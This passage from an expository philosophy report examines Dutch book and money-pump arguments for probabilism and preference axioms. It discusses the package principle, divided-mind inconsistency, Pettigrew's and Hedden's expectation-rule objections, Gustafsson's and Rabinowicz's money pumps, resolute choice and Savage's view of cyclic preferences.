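A second fan has coherent quotients of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 for the same three propositions. This fan will buy a bet on a draw for 25 cents, buy one on a home win for 35 cents and sell one on "a draw or a home win" for 75 cents. The payouts cancel, and the fan keeps 15 cents whatever the result. Coherent people can therefore have sure gains too, once favourable bets count. They still cannot have sure losses, because the proof of the converse theorem also holds when some of the bets have an expected value above zero.

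| Bets that the agent accepts | Incoherent agent | Coherent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fair only | Sure loss possible, sure gain possible | Neither possible |
| Fair or favourable | Sure loss possible, sure gain possible | Only sure gain possible |

The repair restores the asymmetry, because incoherence now adds the possibility of a sure loss without adding the possibility of a sure gain. Vineberg points out that an incoherent person may still end up winning. The theorem doesn't determine which bets people will be offered, so on the practical reading they have a reason to be coherent only where they have some reason to expect bets that would make them lose.

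### The package principle

Even if a bookie does turn up and the fan is willing to bet, the third premise still relies on the package principle. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states this principle in terms of prices: someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the pair. Only the book against violators of the third law of probability, additivity, needs the principle, because the books against violators of the first two laws each contain a single bet.

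Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the value of a set of bets need not be the sum of their separate values. Vineberg illustrates this with a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for a chance to win enough to buy a magazine. He would not take both, because he might lose all $4 and have to walk. Hájek gives the opposite case, where neither of two prizes is enough to buy a bus ticket but both together are. The pair of bets is then worth much more than the sum of their separate values.

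Bets can also interfere with each other in ways that have nothing to do with the prizes. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood, and he will no longer pay as much for a bet on it. A defender of the argument cannot simply exclude such cases, because someone might be incoherent only about propositions of this kind, and then no permissible book could be made against them.

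The package principle can fail when there are infinitely many choices, even if each choice is good however the others turn out. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and that Eve may eat as many as she likes, but will have to leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She wants most of all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. For each piece, she does better to eat it, but eating every piece is worse for her than eating nothing, because she then has to leave. They conclude that a person open to an infinite Dutch book can be perfectly rational.

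For finite books, the standard reply to Schick is that the bets should pay in utility instead of money, because a unit of utility is by definition always worth the same, while a dollar may be worth more to someone who is a dollar short of the bus fare. The man with $4 would find each bet less attractive once he had accepted the other, so a bookie would have to adjust the prizes to exploit him, until each added a fixed amount of value whatever else the man won or lost. Vineberg notes that nobody has a commodity whose value is fixed in this way to bet with. The reply also assumes that utilities add up across bets, which is close to what Schick denied.

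A further difficulty is where the utilities come from. The usual method is a representation theorem of the kind Ramsey sketched in "Truth and Probability". Ramsey derived both credences and utilities from a person's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. If the person's preferences satisfy axioms such as transitivity, we can represent them as maximising expected utility with coherent credences. Hájek points out that this result is already an argument for probabilism, so anyone who uses it to define utility hardly needs the Dutch book. A Dutch book argument that supports probabilism independently needs an account of utility that does not presuppose coherence, and Hájek leaves open whether there is one.

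### Inconsistency and the divided mind

Ramsey put little weight on the money. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd. He added only afterwards that a cunning bettor could make a book against this person. The football fan, for example, would pay up to 70 cents for a bet on a draw and a bet on a home win together, but only 60 cents for a single bet on "a draw or a home win". Either option pays $1 in total if the match is a draw or a home win, and nothing otherwise.

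Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this into a different reading of the argument, in which the sure loss only illustrates a flaw that exists whether or not anyone bets. Armendt called the flaw "divided-mind inconsistency" and described it as giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time. The third premise becomes the claim that someone open to a Dutch book evaluates the same option in two ways, and the fourth becomes the claim that this is irrational.

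The earlier objections about refusing to bet and never meeting a bookie no longer matter. The Czech book doesn't matter either, because the fan has two prices for the same thing whether the difference loses money or makes it. Ramsey described the flaw more broadly, as a violation of the laws of preference. Hájek finds it plausible that violating transitivity is inconsistent, but less plausible that violating continuity is, which theorists adopt more for mathematical convenience.

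Vineberg doubts that every incoherent person has a divided mind. Someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may have a credence of 0.9 in the theorem and no other opinion that conflicts with it. The same is true of anyone whose only mistake is a credence below 1 in a single logical truth. She also gives the example of a person who has the same credence in every proposition. This person is incoherent but never evaluates two propositions differently.

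A defender of Armendt could answer that a bet paying $1 if a logical truth is true is just a dollar under another description, and that all these people value it at less than a dollar. Skyrms similarly writes that incoherent people's odds depend on how one describes an option. Hájek cautions that two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, and someone who does not see that they are equivalent may lack logical knowledge without contradicting themselves. Ignorance is surely the better diagnosis in the case of Fermat's Last Theorem.

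The divided-mind reading again needs the package principle to cover violations of additivity. A fan who rejects the principle can say that 30 cents and 40 cents are the prices of each bet on its own, and that the pair is worth 60. The fan then gives the pair the same price as the single bet, and so does not have a divided mind. This position is consistent, but there is little reason to hold it in the football case, where the stakes are small, the fan doesn't need a particular sum for something like a bus fare, and neither bet affects the other. Armendt suggests that values generally add up closely enough for the argument. The divided-mind reading is therefore convincing for people with incoherent credences about matters like football results, but weak for people who have merely failed to recognise a logical truth.

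### Taking the betting out of the argument

Even if the flaw is an inconsistency, Armendt locates it in how people value bets. Christensen argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* that this mislocates the flaw. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow has made a mistake about the weather, and it would be odd if that mistake were fundamentally a defect in their preferences. Treating it as one would make sense if credences were simply betting preferences, as de Finetti thought.

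But anyone who treats coherence as a norm must admit that people can be confident of rain without being at least as confident of "rain or snow". Christensen asks why a credence that can fail to produce the other credences that normally go with it could not also fail to produce the usual willingness to bet. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) adds that credences do much more than guide choices. Growing confidence that a stranger is in the house produces fear, an athlete who expects to fail may perform badly, and patients who are confident in a medicine may improve through the placebo effect. Christensen sees no reason why the connection with preferences should be the one that defines a credence. One can even imagine a being that has credences but wants nothing. If it thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though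 it had no preferences that could be inconsistent.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to make the Dutch book argument work without assuming that people are willing to bet. On their account, a person's credence is the betting quotient they consider fair, whether or not they would bet at it. Incoherent quotients cannot all be fair, because the Dutch book theorem shows that someone who bet at them could be sure to lose. An incoherent person therefore believes something that cannot be true, much like a person with contradictory beliefs.

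Vineberg objects that people can have credences without having the concept of a fair bet. They can also have a credence that they know is not a fair betting quotient. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a formula is a logical truth or a logical falsehood may have a credence of 0.5 in it while knowing that the fair quotient is either 0 or 1.

Christensen avoids these objections by proposing a weaker connection between credences and bets. On his view, a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning that, other things being equal, it justifies evaluating bets at those odds as fair, even if the believer has no view about the bets. If someone can work out how to exploit a set of odds for a sure gain without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with the odds. If one person's beliefs sanction all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs, even if that person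 has no interest in gambling.

The package principle is a problem here too, because beliefs might sanction each of two bets without sanctioning both together. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. If a simple agent has incoherent beliefs, they sanction a set of bets that is certain to lose money, the only thing the agent values. He concluded that such beliefs are defective in simple agents, and therefore in anyone else who holds them.

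Patrick Maher and Vineberg both reply that these arguments still rely implicitly on preferences. Maher argues that Howson and Urbach cannot explain what a fair bet is without appealing to preference or utility. Vineberg similarly argues that a simple agent's beliefs sanction the losing bets only in combination with a particular way of valuing money, so the argument does not show that the same beliefs would be defective in someone with other values.

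This objection seems correct. Credences alone do not make 30 cents a fair price, since a fair price also depends on how much the person values the prize and the money. Christensen did not claim a conclusive proof. He acknowledged that he relied on a connection found in expected utility theory, which already requires coherence, but he thought that people who knew nothing of the theory could still find the connection intuitive.

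### How credences are supposed to lead to bets

Pettigrew develops this difficulty in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019). He imagines Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. The argument assumes that Joachim will buy a £100 bet on the first proposition for £50 and sell a £100 bet on the second for £40, which costs him at least £10 whatever is true of Sarah. Pettigrew argues that no account of the connection between Joachim's credences and his bets makes it plausible both that he will make these bets and that he is irrational.

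If the connection has to hold whenever someone has the credences, the assumption is false, for the reasons Christensen gave. To consider a connection that is only very likely to hold, Pettigrew imagines someone with a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true. If each credence independently has a 99% chance of leading to the corresponding bet, the chance that the person makes all 1,000 bets is about 1 in 23,000. It is hard to see a serious fault in credences that so rarely lead to the loss. If the loss does occur, the fault could lie in how the person responds to the credences.

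Perhaps, then, Joachim's credences rationally require him to make the bets. Pettigrew thinks this makes the argument self-defeating. If the argument succeeds, Joachim's credences are irrational, and rationality requires him to correct them and bet according to the corrected ones. His present credences would then not require him to make the losing bets. The same problem arises if they merely permit the bets.

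Even if each credence gives Joachim only some reason to make the corresponding bet, which other reasons can outweigh, the sure loss doesn't show that he is irrational, because a rational person can have some reason for each of two transactions that together lose money. Someone may believe that a car is two years old, which is some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and also that it has done 200,000 miles, which is some reason to sell it for £500. Doing both would lose £4,500, but it isn't irrational to hold both beliefs.

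The charge of self-defeat may be avoidable. A defender can suppose that Joachim's credences are rational. He should then act on them, which means accepting bets that guarantee a loss. If rational credences never require this, his credences are not rational after all. This version of the argument relies only on what rational credences require, so its success does not undermine its own premise. It still assumes that Joachim's credences together would require both bets at those prices, which the package principle and disputes about utility put in doubt.

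### Evaluating options with incoherent credences

Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) presents Dutch book arguments as attempts to show that incoherent credences always guide action badly in some way that need not involve a bookie. In his summary of a draft, *The Dutch Book Arguments*, he concedes that two objections require completely redesigned arguments and that he has no response to another. He had already offered one redesign in response to Brian Hedden, who in 2013 questioned whether incoherent people should pay the prices that Dutch book arguments assume.

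Hedden proposed that people should instead follow the standard expectation rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, using their own credences as the probabilities. For coherent people the two methods agree. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, shows how they can differ with the example of Cináed, who is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it will not. According to the usual Dutch book argument, he should be willing to sell a £100 bet on rain for £65. But if utility is proportional to money, the expected value of the sale is 0.6 × −£35 + 0.2 × £65, or −£8, so by the expectation rule he should refuse. Hedden found incoherent credences that never lead to a Dutch book for someone who follows this rule.

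People with such credences may still have other problems. For some incoherent people, the expectation rule gives different answers depending on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose that Cináed now has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but also 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, 0.3 in a dry day with wind and 0.3 in a dry day without it. He must pay £4 for either a £10 bet on rain or a £10 bet against it. If he considers only whether it will rain, the bet on rain has an expected value of £2 and the bet against it has an expected value of zero. If he considers the wind as well, his credences in rain add up to only 0.4, and the two values are swapped. His choice depends on how he lists the possibilities, as Ramsey complained, even though nobody is trying to exploit him.

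Incoherent people who follow the expectation rule can also choose an option that is worse than another in every possible case. Pettigrew's example, which uses Hedden's credences, has three possibilities, which this report treats as the results of a football match. Someone has a credence of 0.7 in a home win and 0 in "a draw or an away win", but also 0.8 in "a home win or a draw" and 0 in an away win. The table gives the utility of two options for each result.

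| Option | Home win | Draw | Away win | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

The person prefers option B even though option A is better whatever happens. The expected utilities of A and B are calculated from different credences because A has the same utility for a draw and an away win, while B has the same utility for a home win and a draw. The example involves only one choice between two options, so it does not depend on the package principle.

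Pettigrew proves that the expectation rule always ranks the better option higher in such cases only if the person's credences are coherent or become coherent when multiplied by some constant. Someone whose credences are all exactly half of coherent ones, including 0.5 in every tautology, avoids this problem, because halving every expected utility leaves the ranking unchanged. To criticise this person, Pettigrew has to bring back the usual betting price for people who have some credence in a proposition and none in its negation.

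Pettigrew defends this with the example of Dima and Esther, who both have a credence of 0 that it will stay dry. Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under the expectation rule, both should be willing to pay £99 for a £100 bet on rain, since neither gives any weight to losing. Pettigrew thinks that Dima could reasonably refuse to pay more than £1. If the same pricing applies to tautologies, the person with halved credences will accept £50 for a bet on which they are certain to pay out £100.

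Vineberg reaches a similar position without these theorems. She accepts that incoherence is a defect in how people evaluate options, provided that their credences guide their evaluations through the expectation rule and the payoffs are in utility. Such a person can regard each of several bets as fair even though together they guarantee a loss, and the conflict comes from their own attitudes, not from ignorance of a fact the bookie knows. The objections about refusing to bet and the Czech book do not defeat this argument. It shows less about people who do not evaluate options this way, and Vineberg asks why an incoherent person should have to accept the expectation rule.

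Vineberg also doubts that the defect always makes someone irrational. Trying to remove every inconsistency that depends on an obscure logical truth would be hopeless for most people and would distract them from better uses of their time. A person could avoid the problem by refusing to form an opinion about a difficult theorem, but she does not think this would make them more rational than someone who weighs the incomplete evidence and becomes fairly confident that the theorem is true.

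## How incoherent preferences lead to a sure loss

The case for preference axioms such as transitivity and independence needs a separate argument, the money pump, because the Dutch book theorem does not restrict preferences. A money pump is harder to construct than a Dutch book because the agent makes several choices in sequence and can anticipate the later ones.

### The standard money pump

The coffee drinker from the earlier example prefers a cup with one lump of sugar (A) to a cup with two (B), two lumps to three (C), and three lumps to one. The drinker starts with A. A café owner offers to swap it for C, and the drinker accepts. The owner then offers to swap C for B, and the drinker accepts again. When the owner offers to swap B for A for a 10-cent fee, the drinker pays, and now has A again but 10 cents less. The owner can repeat the series as long as the drinker's preferences stay the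 same.

The last trade works only if the drinker prefers A to B by enough to pay for the swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would still prefer a slightly soured version of it. The margin can be tiny, because the drinker only has to pay something for what they could have kept for free. If the margin is smaller than the smallest coin, the owner can ask the drinker to accept a small chance of losing the coin. The drinker must give up something they care about, which need not be money, because someone who doesn't care about money can give it away without being irrational.

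A− means the drinker has the cup with one lump and 10 cents less money. The drinker prefers A to A−, A− to B, and C to both A and A−.

This drinker is myopic, meaning they treat each offer as if it were their only choice. A naive drinker instead looks at every cup the series could lead to, chooses one to aim for, and starts towards it without considering whether they will choose differently later. With cyclic preferences no cup is best, so Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better than it and also better than everything it is better than. The rule excludes A−, because A is better than both A− and B, and B is the only cup that A− is better than. But it permits the drinker to aim for B and accept the first two trades. The drinker must then choose between B and A−, and takes A− because they prefer it to B.

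### An agent who looks ahead

Losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality, so the loss would show irrationality only if the drinker knew all the offers in advance. But a drinker who knows them can use backward induction, which means predicting their later choices and using those predictions to choose now. At the last offer, they would swap B for A−, so accepting the second offer would lead to A−. Refusing the second offer would leave them with C, which they prefer to A−, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, so they accept it, keep C and pay nothing.

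Edward McClennen concluded in 1990 that money pumps work only on short-sighted people, and Rabinowicz argued similarly in 1995. Two years later, Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people with foresight, which he published in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses.

The café owner makes three offers, each depending on which cup the drinker is holding: C for A, B for C, or A− for B. The drinker would accept the last offer whatever it was, so they would end up with C if they held A before it, B if they held C, and A− if they held B. If they accept the first offer, they hold C when the second comes. Accepting the second offer leads to B and then to A−, while refusing it leads to B, so they would accept and finish with A−. If they refuse the first offer, they still hold A and get the same offer again. Accepting it this time leads to C and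 then to B, while refusing it leads to C, so they would accept and finish with B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A− and B. The drinker prefers A−, so they make all three trades and end up paying for the cup they started with.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about what the drinker expects to do after a mistake. Suppose they expect that, if they accepted the first offer, they would foolishly refuse both later ones and be left with C. They still expect to choose sensibly after refusing the first offer, which leads to B. Since they prefer B to C, they should refuse the first offer and end up with B without paying. Accepting it would then be a mistake, so the drinker expects to choose foolishly later only if they have already done so once. We can rule out this prediction only by assuming that people keep trusting their own rationality even after they have acted irrationally.

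### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this assumption by reordering the offers. The drinker again starts with A, but now accepting an offer ends the series, and refusing it leads to the next offer.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 10 cents and keep A | A− | B | Accept |
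| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

Backward induction starts from the bottom row. At the third offer, the drinker would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the drinker would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B. The drinker takes A−, paying 10 cents to keep a cup they could have kept by refusing all three offers.

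The drinker needs less trust in their future rationality here, because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Suppose refusing the first two offers would be rational. The drinker would then reach the third offer without having made a mistake, and could trust themselves to take C. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake after all. So if refusing the first offer is rational, the drinker can trust themselves to take B at the second. But they prefer A− to B, so refusing the first offer is a mistake too. The argument never depends on what the drinker would do after an irrational choice.

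No similar proof works for the pump with repeated offers, because accepting the first offer leads to further choices, and a drinker who thinks accepting might be a mistake has no guarantee of choosing well afterwards.

The construction also works for longer cycles, and the payment can be very large. Suppose the drinker will always pay one cent more for the cup they prefer, however much the cups cost. The owner plans a series of more than 100 million offers. The last is C for 1 cent, and refusing it leaves the drinker with A for free. The offer before that is B for 2 cents, the one before that is A for 3 cents, and so on back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The drinker prefers each offer to the next one despite the extra cent, so backward induction leads them to accept the first, even though they could keep A for free by refusing every offer.

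Neither the standard money pump nor the upfront one works on everyone. A myopic drinker refuses the first upfront offer because they won't pay for a cup they already hold.

| Way of choosing | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays for A | Gets C for free |
| Naive | May pay for A | Gets B or C for free |
| Backward induction | Gets C for free | Pays for A |

"A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (Gustafsson, *Mind*, April 2025) describes a single money pump for all three kinds of agent. Minimally sophisticated agents use backward induction but need not expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. The article illustrates a cycle with an impossible staircase on which A looks higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces the picture.

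Other philosophers have tried to avoid backward induction. Tom Dougherty's agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, swaps a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and pays to swap a unit of B for one of A. The agent prefers to make each trade whatever they do about the others, but all three trades together leave them with the same goods and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the value of an extra unit doesn't depend on how many the agent has. John Cantwell's agent chooses among three branches and on each pays for something that was available for free. But this agent may end up with an option they prefer to the one they started with, so it is unclear whether anyone has exploited them.

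### What the payment shows

Paying 10 cents at the first upfront offer is arguably sensible. The drinker cannot make their later self refuse C, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep A for free. Gustafsson agrees that the choice seems rational, but he argues that the preferences are at fault because the cycle prevents the drinker from securing A.

Brian Hedden compares such agents to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people who each choose rationally both do worse than if they had cooperated. If their loss doesn't show that either player is irrational, perhaps the drinker's loss doesn't either. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players wanting different things. The drinker has the same preferences at every offer and knows what they chose earlier, so their earlier and later selves should have no trouble coordinating.

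Rabinowicz doubts that exploitation proves irrationality. In *Money Pump with Foresight* he compares his pump with the Dutch book against people who violate Reflection, which also needs a persistent bookie. The woman who will forget her spaghetti dinner violates Reflection and faces a loss without being irrational, so perhaps the same is true of someone with cyclic preferences. The comparison is imperfect, because she loses money when her credence changes between the bets, while the drinker's preferences never change. When Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published the upfront pump, they left open whether it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

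### Violations of transitivity without a strict cycle

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump does not establish transitivity, because it covers only cycles of strict preference. The drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one, so these preferences contain no such cycle.

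Small charges can turn this pattern into a strict cycle. Suppose that one lump is free, two lumps cost 1 cent and three lumps cost 2 cents. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, as long as the better taste is worth more than 2 cents to them. They prefer one lump to two because the cups taste the same to them and the first is cheaper, and they prefer two lumps to three for the same reason. The upfront pump now works on these three priced cups. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this method, which assumes that a small charge always breaks a tie. That holds for indifference but may not hold for a preferential gap, so gaps need a different pump.

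### A pump against violations of independence

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump that works on someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

Suppose this person holds a ticket that depends on a die and a coin. If the die shows 5 or 6, the ticket pays nothing. If it shows 1 to 4, they toss the coin, and the ticket pays $3 million on heads and nothing on tails. The ticket therefore gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Before the roll, an exploiter offers to go away if the person pays $100. If they refuse and the die shows 1 to 4, the exploiter will offer to replace the coin toss with $1 million for certain.

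| Plan | Die 1–4, heads | Die 1–4, tails | Die 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 and keep the ticket | $3 million − $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse both offers | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse the first offer, accept the second | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Each column has a probability of one third. After a roll of 1 to 4, this person would take the certain million, because they prefer it to an even chance of $3 million. They know this in advance, so refusing the first offer would give them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They would rather pay $100 for a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they accept the first offer. Yet refusing both offers would have left them $100 better off in every column.

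The pump as described works only when mixing in a third option reverses a preference, but the usual independence axiom also rules out mixtures that turn a preference into indifference. Suppose that someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Gustafsson reduces the $1 million prize slightly, say to $999,900. If the reduction is small enough, the person still prefers the reduced prize for certain to the even chance of $3 million, but now prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of the reduced prize. This is a reversal, so the pump works as before. This step assumes that preferences are transitive and complete, while the pump against reversals requires neither assumption.

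A more famous violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In Gustafsson's scheme for exploiting them, a coin toss determines which of the two less preferred lotteries they hold, and they are then offered the preferred alternative for a fee. They would pay whichever way the coin landed. But before the toss, their overall chances are the same whether they would swap in both cases or in neither: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. They would therefore rather pay a smaller fee before the toss to prevent the later offers, although they could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

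### Why continuity gets a weaker argument

The person who would not accept any chance of death for a second candy bar violates continuity. If they hold two bars along with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, they will pay at least 10 cents to remove the risk, as long as they prefer two bars less 10 cents to one bar. They will also pay at least 10 cents to remove a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance.

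The person gets something for the 10 cents, so this isn't a true money pump. But the exploiter gives up only an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities, which Gustafsson describes as arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. His argument needs a new premise, that a rational agent will not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change. He grants that this may be less plausible than the premise that a rational agent will not pay for nothing. One objection is that someone who regards death as infinitely worse than losing a candy bar has a good reason to pay. Gustafsson thinks it is fanatical to pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small change in the chance of something, but he concedes that infinite differences in preference might justify it.

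Someone can violate continuity without being exposed to a sure loss, according to Gustafsson, who cites work by Kowalczyk. An example is a person who ranks lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome and looks at better outcomes only to break ties. If their ranking of the outcomes themselves is complete and transitive, their preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity, and no money pump can bring them to a sure loss.

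### Whether coherent agents are safe

An agent who maximises expected utility is safe from every money pump with a finite number of offers. Their later choices agree with their initial ranking of whole plans, so backward induction leads them to a plan that was best from the start, and never to a soured version of something when they could have had the original. This result is the counterpart for money pumps of the converse Dutch book theorem.

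Infinite series are more troublesome, as they are for Dutch books. Suppose an exploiter offers someone a little more money at each step, and the person can stop at any time and keep what they have accepted. If they never stop, they must give it all back and pay a penalty. Each offer looks worth accepting, but accepting them all is worse than refusing the first.

Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the person to accept every offer. If it did, they could predict at the start that accepting the first offer would lead to the penalty, so by backward induction they should refuse it. Stopping at once is not always right either, because in a variant of the case the first chance to stop costs money. He only sketches an account of what the person should do instead.

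### Decision-tree separability and resolute choice

Every use of backward induction above assumes decision-tree separability, which means that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At the third upfront offer, for example, the drinker compares A with C and ignores the offers they have already refused. If those offers could matter, the drinker might have a reason to keep A, and we could no longer predict that they would take C.

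In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson explained that he isn't assuming agents have poor memories. They may remember what they could have had, but he thinks remembering this gives them no reason to choose differently now.

The main way to deny separability is resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan even if one later prefers otherwise. A resolute drinker plans at the start to refuse all three upfront offers, and keeps A even when they could swap it for C. McClennen developed the idea in a 1990 book. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes his theory as one in which an agent's present and future selves can cooperate for their common benefit, whereas backward induction treats them like players in a game who cannot cooperate. A fundamental problem, according to the same paper, is whether people are psychologically capable of this.

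Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works. If the drinker keeps A while still preferring C, they choose against their own preference. He considers this irrational, because their preferences already take into account everything they care about. David Gauthier defended such choices on the grounds that the drinker does better with the plan, which gets them A, than they would have done without it, when they would have ended up with A−. Gustafsson answers, following Michael Bratman, that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it by the third offer, when A− is unavailable and the alternative to A is C.

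Adopting the plan may change the drinker's preferences, so that they no longer want C. They then avoid the loss, but only by giving up their cyclic preferences. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument, and he is not worried by evidence that real people do not let anyone money-pump them indefinitely.

Or perhaps the plan makes it impossible to accept C, as the ropes made it impossible for Odysseus to steer towards the Sirens. Most plans do not remove abilities. If the drinker can bind themselves, doing so is an additional option at the start, which the original pump did not contain. An exploiter can also choose a situation where binding oneself loses more than it saves.

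The drinker might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being money-pumped, and count this as part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, because merely having made a plan gives the drinker no reason to keep it, and an opportunity already lost is a sunk cost. Under a more modest rule, agents keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. This doesn't help the drinker, who prefers C to A, though it matters for agents with preferential gaps.

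Gustafsson's replies to Gauthier and to people who care about their plans both assume that a reason for adopting a plan stops counting once the alternatives are gone. This assumption is very close to separability, and a follower of McClennen would reject it. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* questions another premise, that everything an agent cares about is part of some describable final outcome.

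The dispute over separability may therefore be a standoff, but resolute choice is still an awkward defence of cyclic preferences. A resolute drinker must first choose a plan, and whichever cup they aim for, they prefer another. At the third offer, they save 10 cents by ignoring one of the preferences they wanted to keep.

Some philosophers think resolute choice would protect an agent from exploitation but deny that rationality requires it. Rabinowicz argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but that rationality applies to each action locally and so does not require resoluteness. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, describes a man called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel considers reasonable. Rabinowicz's pump ruins George because George uses backward induction. George would be safe if he could choose resolutely, but Sobel regards his inability to do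 so as a misfortune rather than a fault. If Sobel is right, someone can be open to exploitation without being irrational.

### Cyclic preferences at a single time

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed an argument that avoids the disputes about foresight and resolute choice. He returned to Mr. S., who has cyclic preferences among three academic jobs, and imagined the department head offering him all three at once. Whichever job Mr. S. chooses, he prefers another. If this is what makes his preferences irrational, the argument doesn't need a series of trades to show that they are.

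Piper (2014) argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a single choice cannot involve a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses only once, he chooses the job he most prefers, and nothing in that choice reveals a preference for another. A cycle can appear only when he makes several conflicting comparisons, one after another. On this view, a money pump reveals a fault in a pattern of choices over time but shows nothing about preferences held at one moment. Memory and planning are then essential to the problem. Piper thinks that an agent without these abilities cannot choose rationally, and therefore that McClennen's solution is still relevant.

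Piper's argument depends on the theory that preferences are whatever a person's choices reveal, which Piper attributes to Davidson and his colleagues. Piper acknowledges that Gustafsson may reject this theory, but thinks he would then need to offer an alternative. *Money-Pump Arguments* later offered one by treating preferences as dispositions. Mr. S. can have three such dispositions at the same moment, just as a calculator can be disposed to give three different answers to three different sums. His preferences can therefore be cyclic at a single moment, even though it takes time to reveal the cycle.

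Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that the single-choice argument faces objections parallel to those against the original pump. One weakness is its premise that it is irrational to choose an option when one prefers another available option. A defender of cyclic preferences can instead adopt the rule for naive choosers described earlier, which permits Mr. S. to take any of the three jobs. The upfront pump doesn't need this premise, because even someone who thinks any of the three jobs is a reasonable choice will find it hard to defend paying for one they already had.

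## Whether incoherent attitudes count as preferences

Defenders of money-pump arguments assume that the coffee drinker has cyclic preferences and argue that having them is irrational. Leonard Savage, Donald Davidson and Adrian Piper each held some version of the view that nobody can have such preferences, because coherence is part of what it is to have a preference. They disagreed about how much coherence a preference requires and how much an incoherent person loses.

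### Savage's three preferences side by side

When Savage caught a cycle in his own preferences, he felt much the same discomfort as when he caught himself in contradictory beliefs, according to Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*. In a passage that Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Savage wrote that when he considered the three supposed preferences side by side, he found that at least one of them "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". As an argument, this becomes:

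1. Anyone who looks at three cyclic preferences together stops accepting at least one of them.
2. A ranking that a person no longer accepts is not one of their preferences.
3. Therefore, nobody has three cyclic preferences while looking at them together.

This argument requires coherence only among the three preferences, and only while the person is thinking about them. It removes at least one of them and may leave the other two. The words "not any more" also suggest that the lost preference was real until Savage examined it.

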